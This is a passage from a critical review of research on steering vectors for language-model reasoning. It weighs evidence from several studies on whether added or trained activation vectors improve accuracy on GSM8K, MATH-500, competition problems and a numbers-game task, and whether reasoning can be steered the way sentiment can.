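The two large gains for Llama are uncertain. They come from greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. When Wang and Lei instead averaged over five sampled answers, the gain fell from 6.3 points to 2.5 on deduction and from 6.9 points to 0.1 on abduction. The abduction task offers two options, so guessing would give about 50%, well above Llama's score with or without the vector. Wang and Lei also left unfinished responses out of the accuracy figures for both tasks, so a vector could change the score by changing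 which responses reached an answer, without correcting any wrong answers.

The three vectors were nearly at right angles to one another, yet each raised Llama's score on GSM8K. Llama scored 76.26% without steering, 78.31% with the deductive vector, 77.75% with the inductive one and 78.24% with the abductive one. Wang and Lei then retrained the vectors to be more alike while keeping each close to features specific to its own kind of reasoning, and the scores rose to 79.37%, 78.33% and 78.62%.

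Højer and colleagues interpreted a similar transfer, between bAbI and GSM8K, as a sign that their vectors captured something general about reasoning. This is harder to accept for Wang and Lei's three vectors, which are nearly at right angles to each other but gave almost the same gain. Each vector may strengthen a different ability that GSM8K requires. Alternatively, many directions might help, perhaps by making the model's working more explicit. For example, the strong prompt for deduction asks for a brief reasoning process and the weak one does not, and the resulting vector makes words such as "therefore" and "since" more likely. Wang and Lei do not report results for random vectors, which would help to decide between these explanations.

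The choice of examples may matter as much as the formula. *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) examined a method that uses keywords to find where a reasoning behaviour begins in a model's working. At 93.3% of these places, the behaviour did not reliably recur when the model continued from the same point again. Vectors built from the stable places, with question-specific content removed, reached 78.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. This was 5% better than SEAL, an earlier steering method, but it does not measure the gain over no steering.

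### Settings fixed in advance

In *RealControlBench*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) chose their settings and ran their final test on separate problems, which the 2025 study did not do. They divided MATH-500 into 160 problems for building vectors, 60 for choosing the layer and strength, and 280 for a single final test. They then applied the same settings to 40 problems from AMC 2023 and 30 from AIME 2024, two mathematics competitions. To build the vectors, they used correct solutions by GPT-5.1, a much stronger model, as positive examples and the steered model's own solutions, right or wrong, as negative examples.

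| Model and test | Unsteered | Prompted | Mean difference | PCA of differences | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 81.43% | 79.29% | 83.93% | 82.86% | 84.29% |
| Qwen3-8B, AMC | 60.00% | 57.50% | 60.00% | 60.00% | 60.00% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME | 10.00% | 20.00% | 10.00% | 26.67% | 16.67% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 48.57% | 52.14% | 46.07% | 49.64% | 51.79% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, AMC | 25.00% | 22.50% | 30.00% | 35.00% | 27.50% |
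| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, AIME | 6.67% | 6.67% | 10.00% | 3.33% | 3.33% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it, MATH-500 | 50.36% | 47.86% | 50.36% | 49.64% | 51.07% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it, AMC | 12.50% | 7.50% | 12.50% | 15.00% | 12.50% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it, AIME | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

PCA of differences is the method closest to the one Højer and colleagues used. With it, Qwen got four more answers right on the held-out MATH-500 problems, Llama got three more and Gemma got two fewer, a net gain of five answers out of 840, or 0.6 percentage points. With the mean difference, Qwen got seven more right and Llama seven fewer, so there was no net gain. The linear probe did better, with 19 more correct answers, or 2.3 percentage points.

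Gains on MATH-500 did not consistently carry over to the competitions. All three vectors in the table raised Qwen's MATH-500 score, but none changed its AMC score. With PCA of differences, Llama got four more answers right on AMC and one fewer on AIME. Qwen's rise on AIME from 3 correct answers to 8 is the most striking result. If steering corrected five answers and spoiled none, this would happen by chance about 3% of the time, but Cai and colleagues made more than 30 such comparisons across the two competitions.

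The layer and strength were also chosen using scores on 60 problems. Such scores have a standard error of up to 6.5 points, so the chosen settings may have been far from the best. The held-out scores fairly estimate what this procedure achieves, but a larger development set might have led to better settings.

In a separate test on all 500 problems, Cai and colleagues tried to shorten the models' reasoning with vectors. No vector shortened Qwen's or Gemma's reasoning by more than 3.2%. A mean-difference vector shortened Llama's reasoning by 19.3% but cut its accuracy from 50.6% to 30.6%. Prompting Llama to be brief shortened its reasoning by 29.6% and reduced accuracy only to 47.2%.

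## Can reasoning be steered like sentiment or other concepts?

Højer and colleagues make three claims of increasing strength. The weakest is that a control vector can change a model's performance on reasoning tasks, much as other vectors change the emotional tone of its text or its skill at chess. In their discussion, they suggest that models encode the ability to do well on reasoning tasks in a similar way to emotional tone. In the summary for general readers, Højer says the results suggest that reasoning is no different from a model's other information processing.

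None of these forms comes with a definition of reasoning, and Højer, Jarvis and Heinrich rely instead on tasks that other researchers class as reasoning. These tasks are enough to measure accuracy, but a vector could raise accuracy on them in several ways. It might make the model write out steps it would otherwise skip. It might change how the model behaves while working, such as how often it expresses doubt about a result or backtracks. Or it might make the steps correct more often.

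Sentiment is a good comparison for written steps and backtracking, which are recognisable in a text whatever its subject, but a poor one for correctness. Cheerful replies share something that a vector could encode, whereas the right answers to two sums may have nothing in common. Chess is a closer comparison because it is a skill. A model trained on records of human games may have learned to imitate both weak and strong players, and a vector could then improve its play by making it imitate the strong ones more. Language models have also learned from both good and bad solutions, so a similar vector for reasoning is at least conceivable.

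### Written steps and second thoughts

Several studies have found directions linked to the form of a model's working. Hong and colleagues (2025) derived one from their contrast between reasoning and memory questions. Tang and colleagues (2025) found a general representation of long chains of thought, the extended working some models write before a final answer. Neither result shows that the model also represents whether its working is right, since a long chain of thought can be wrong. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff and colleagues steered behaviours within the working, including backtracking and expressing uncertainty.

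Changing such behaviour can greatly raise accuracy. *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models* describes using a vector to suppress reflection, in which a model stops to question earlier steps. This raised a small reasoning model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 60.8% to 78.4% and shortened its average answer from 1,547 words to 1,008. Asking the model to reflect less raised accuracy only to 67.2%.

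The researchers also varied the steering strength of SEAL, the earlier method they built on. Accuracy was 18.2% without steering, 42.6% with strong suppression of reflection and 3.8% with strong encouragement of it. One would hope for a similar graded response in both directions when steering sentiment.

However, the test behind these lower scores limited the model to 1,024 tokens, and a model that keeps questioning itself may reach the limit before it answers. The researchers' own method gained 32.2 percentage points with that limit and 17.6 with a limit of 4,096 tokens, the highest they used. Much of the improvement therefore probably comes from finishing in time, and a higher limit might shrink it further.

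### What trained steering vectors do

Højer and colleagues computed their vectors from activations. Vectors of the same form can also be trained by optimising them on a task. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) kept the weights of four models fixed and used reinforcement learning to train one vector for each layer. Each model wrote several solutions to a problem, solutions with the correct final answer received a reward, and training adjusted the vectors to make rewarded solutions more likely.

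After training on GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 87.2% on test problems, up from 66.0% and equal to its score after full training of its weights. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a base model, rose from 0.6% to 73.8%, against 78.9% with full training. These gains overstate the improvement in reasoning. An answer counted only if the model marked it with a particular formatting command, which probably explains much of why Qwen's initial score was so low. Llama's initial score was also low compared with the 76.3% that Wang and Lei measured for the same model without steering.

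In a second study, *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) examined what such vectors change. Their main model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which specialises in mathematics. With greedy decoding, trained vectors at every layer raised its average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 24.8% to 42.6%, compared with 46.0% for full training. The table compares this model with Llama when the trained models sample tokens according to their probabilities.

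| Model | Unsteered, random choice | Unsteered, greedy | Trained vectors, random choice | Full training, random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 14.3% | 24.8% | 42.9% | 43.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 11.7% | 21.5% | 25.8% | 26.4% |

Steering more than doubles Llama's score with random sampling, but the unsteered model already reaches 21.5% with greedy decoding. Much of Llama's gain could therefore come from steering making its choices less random. Qwen's gain is too large to explain this way.

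The researchers then trained vectors one layer at a time. The last layer is the easiest to interpret because no later layer processes the result. Apart from a final rescaling, adding a vector **s** there changes the score z of a token v to

$$z_v' = z_v + \mathbf{u}_v \cdot \mathbf{s}$$

where **u** is the list of numbers that the model uses to calculate that token's score. The vector therefore raises the scores of certain tokens by the same amount in every problem. In Qwen, it raised "To" the most.

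Adding a fixed amount to a token's score matters only where the token is already plausible. Adding 3 multiplies the token's odds by e³, or about 20. If "To" has a 10% chance of opening an answer, its chance rises to 69%, but a one-in-a-million chance in the middle of a calculation rises to only one in 50,000. This is why the effect falls mostly on the first word.

The last-layer vector alone raised Qwen's score from 14.3% to 29.4%. Adding "To" to the end of each prompt raised the unsteered model's score by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of that gain. "To" presumably leads to openings such as "To solve this problem, we need to", which introduce a worked solution. In Llama, the last-layer vector made "Step" more likely, but adding that word to the prompt raised the score only from 11.7% to 13.4%.

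Vectors at other layers affect more than how an answer opens. In Qwen, the vector for the second-to-last layer also favoured "calculations" over "solution", which the researchers suggest may make the model less likely to finish too early. A single vector at layer 16, near the middle of the model, raised the score to 40.1%, although the researchers could not explain its effect as precisely. This result matters for the 2025 claim because Højer and colleagues also added one vector at a middle layer. It shows that a fixed vector there can improve accuracy far more than theirs did, at least in a model specialised in mathematics. Their small gains may therefore reflect how they chose the vector's direction more than any limit on what a vector can do.

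But the trained vectors are not evidence of one general direction for reasoning. If there were one, the change made by a vector at one layer should resemble the vectors trained for later layers. In Qwen, the change made by layer 10's vector has a cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle) of 0.51 with the vector for layer 11, but only 0.09 with the one for layer 19. Sinii and colleagues conclude that vectors at different layers work through different mechanisms.

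### Reading correctness without being able to steer it

Nwadike and colleagues looked for a direction that represents correctness. Their task, ChainSearch, is based on a numbers game in which the player combines some of six numbers to reach a target. With 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and a target of 425, multiplying 6 by 75 is a mistake because no further moves can reach the target. Multiplying 10 by 50 is a good start because 500 − 75 = 425. The researchers trained a model with only 3 million parameters to write out its search, including dead ends and returns to earlier positions. Unlike in GSM8K, every intermediate position can be labeled exactly by whether the target is still reachable.

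Linear probes could predict from the model's activations whether its final answer would be correct. By the end of the working, their AUROC was about 0.94, meaning that they scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure about 94% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The model has written most of its solution by then, which makes the prediction easier, but the probes also did better than chance early on.

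Steering along such directions did not reliably help. In the 256-problem test, mean-difference vectors corrected 5 answers and spoiled 4, vectors optimised to make correct answers more likely corrected 5 and spoiled 3, and the probes' directions corrected 3 and spoiled 7. Steering at more points in the working changed more answers, mostly for the worse.

This is probably because the probes detect the results of good intermediate steps. When a search is going well, the remaining numbers may include an obvious route to the target, and the activations will reflect this. Adding a vector can make the activations resemble those of a good position, but it doesn't change the numbers in the text, so the model still has to find the right calculation.

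How far these results apply to larger models is uncertain. Mistral-7B has more than 2,000 times as many parameters and has learned many ways of answering a question. The small model learned only to write out searches, so steering could not help it by eliciting steps it would otherwise leave out. ChainSearch is therefore a good test of whether a vector can improve the steps themselves, but it gives little evidence about whether steering can raise a general model's scores.

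The 256-problem test is also too small to rule out a modest benefit. For the mean-difference vectors, the estimated gain is 0.4 percentage points with a standard error of 1.2, so a true gain of 2 points remains possible. The lack of consistent improvement across many layers, positions and strengths is stronger evidence against a benefit than any single test.

Nwadike and colleagues argue that if changes in behaviour can raise accuracy, a vector optimised for correct answers should be able to produce those changes. The trained vectors in Qwen and Llama appear to have done so. Sinii's group used larger models and rewarded complete solutions that the model had written itself, while Nwadike's group raised the probability of a valid final answer. Either difference could explain why only Sinii's group found large gains.

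### Can one vector help with every problem?

One argument that a control vector cannot supply correct reasoning is that the same vector is used for every problem, so it contains nothing specific to any of them. The robe problem requires the step "half of 2 is 1", and the candle problem requires "1 pm to 5 pm is 4 hours". No fixed vector could contain the steps for every problem.

The argument is right that the steps must come from elsewhere, but a fixed vector can still have a different effect on each problem. Write F(**x**) for what the remaining layers compute from an activation **x**. For a small α,

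$$F(\mathbf{x} + \alpha\mathbf{c}) \approx F(\mathbf{x}) + \alpha J(\mathbf{x})\mathbf{c}$$

where J(**x**) is a matrix describing how the output responds to small changes in the activation. The vector **c** is always the same, but J(**x**) depends on the problem. A vector that encouraged the model to write down intermediate results could lead to "1 bolt" in one solution and "4 hours" in another, with the model itself calculating the numbers.

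Sinii and colleagues explain their results on four models by saying that the trained vectors strengthen abilities the models already had. Their reasoning is partly circular because it assumes that a vector can only amplify existing features. The small number of trained values is separate evidence for their explanation. For Llama-3.1-8B, 32 vectors of 4,096 numbers contain about 131,000 values in total, compared with the model's 8 billion parameters. That leaves little room to store a new method of solving problems.

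The researchers' comparison with LoRA gives a rough idea of how much using a fixed vector limits the improvement. LoRA changes the weights, so what it adds to the residual stream depends on the problem. When they trained and tested on GSM8K, LoRA beat the fixed vectors by 2.7 to 5.5 points in the three base models but did 1.8 points worse in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Adapting the change to each problem seems to help, but fixed vectors provided most of the gain.

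If control vectors work by switching on existing abilities, they should help most when a model is not already using those abilities. This fits the large gains in base models and the slight ones in Mistral-7B-Instruct, which already wrote out its working. It is less clear how this would explain the transfer between bAbI and GSM8K. Højer, Jarvis and Heinrich scored only the choice of a single word on bAbI, so a tendency to write out steps could not have improved the result.

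### Steering other concepts is unreliable too

Sentiment may be easier to steer than most concepts. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, used two-answer questions to test mean-difference vectors for 36 aspects of assistant behaviour and personality in Llama 2-7B-Chat. Steering was unreliable for many of these behaviours. Even when it works on average, it can have no effect, or the opposite effect, on some questions. The claim that reasoning can be steered "in the same manner" as other concepts is therefore weaker than the comparison with sentiment suggests.

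Braun found that steering is more reliable when the differences between positive and negative training examples point in similar directions, and when the vector's direction clearly separates the two groups. Braun suggests that steering fails when a single straight direction is a poor approximation of how the model represents a behaviour.

Researchers could make the same measurements for reasoning, although Højer and colleagues do not report them. The differences between solved and unsolved problems may well point in many directions, because problems differ in many ways. Using random characters as the negative examples would probably make the directions more similar, but only because every pair would share the difference between English and gibberish.

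Correctness may be an exception to Braun's pattern. Nwadike's probes separated successes from failures well, but steering along the probes' directions did not help.

Braun also found that different types of prompt produced vectors that pointed in different directions but performed similarly. Wang and Lei found much the same for their three kinds of reasoning. Successful steering with one vector does not prove that a model represents the concept along a single direction.

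### Reasoning or inference?

*On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (Højer, 2025) addresses how to define reasoning, which the earlier paper left open. Common definitions describe reasoning as thinking about something logically and systematically. Højer argues that this does not describe what language models do, and that "inference", in the statistical sense of generalising from data to a prediction, is a better term.

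The argument treats a language model as a Markov kernel, a rule κ that assigns probabilities to the next token given a text x of limited length. If the model's predictions followed the logic of a problem, they should hardly change when someone alters irrelevant details. Højer expresses this condition as

$$\text{TV}\big(\kappa(\cdot \mid x),\, \kappa(\cdot \mid t(x))\big) \leq \varepsilon$$

where t is a change that preserves the logic, such as giving Natalia another name in the problem about clips. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of tokens. If changing the name lowered the probability of the right token from 0.9 to 0.7, ε would have to be at least 0.2. Training a model to predict text does not guarantee a small ε. Højer therefore attributes apparently logical behaviour to regularities in the training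 data.

This argument does not show that language models cannot reason. A theorem-proving program with some randomness in its output could also be described as a Markov kernel, so fitting that description does not rule out logical methods. Imperfect consistency does not show that models cannot reason either. Højer cites the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman on the principle that rational decisions should not depend on irrelevant details, but their research is famous for showing that people violate this principle.

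In the later paper, Højer agrees with the earlier claim that reasoning is not a separate kind of processing in language models. Højer and colleagues had written about improving "reasoning performance" without deciding whether the models reason, but Højer now recommends avoiding the word "reasoning". The new argument rests on definitions and the Markov description, not on steering experiments, so it provides no further evidence that control vectors work. It does suggest a more demanding test of them, because a vector that made a model more logical should make it less sensitive to irrelevant changes in names and wording, as well as more accurate on a fixed set of questions.
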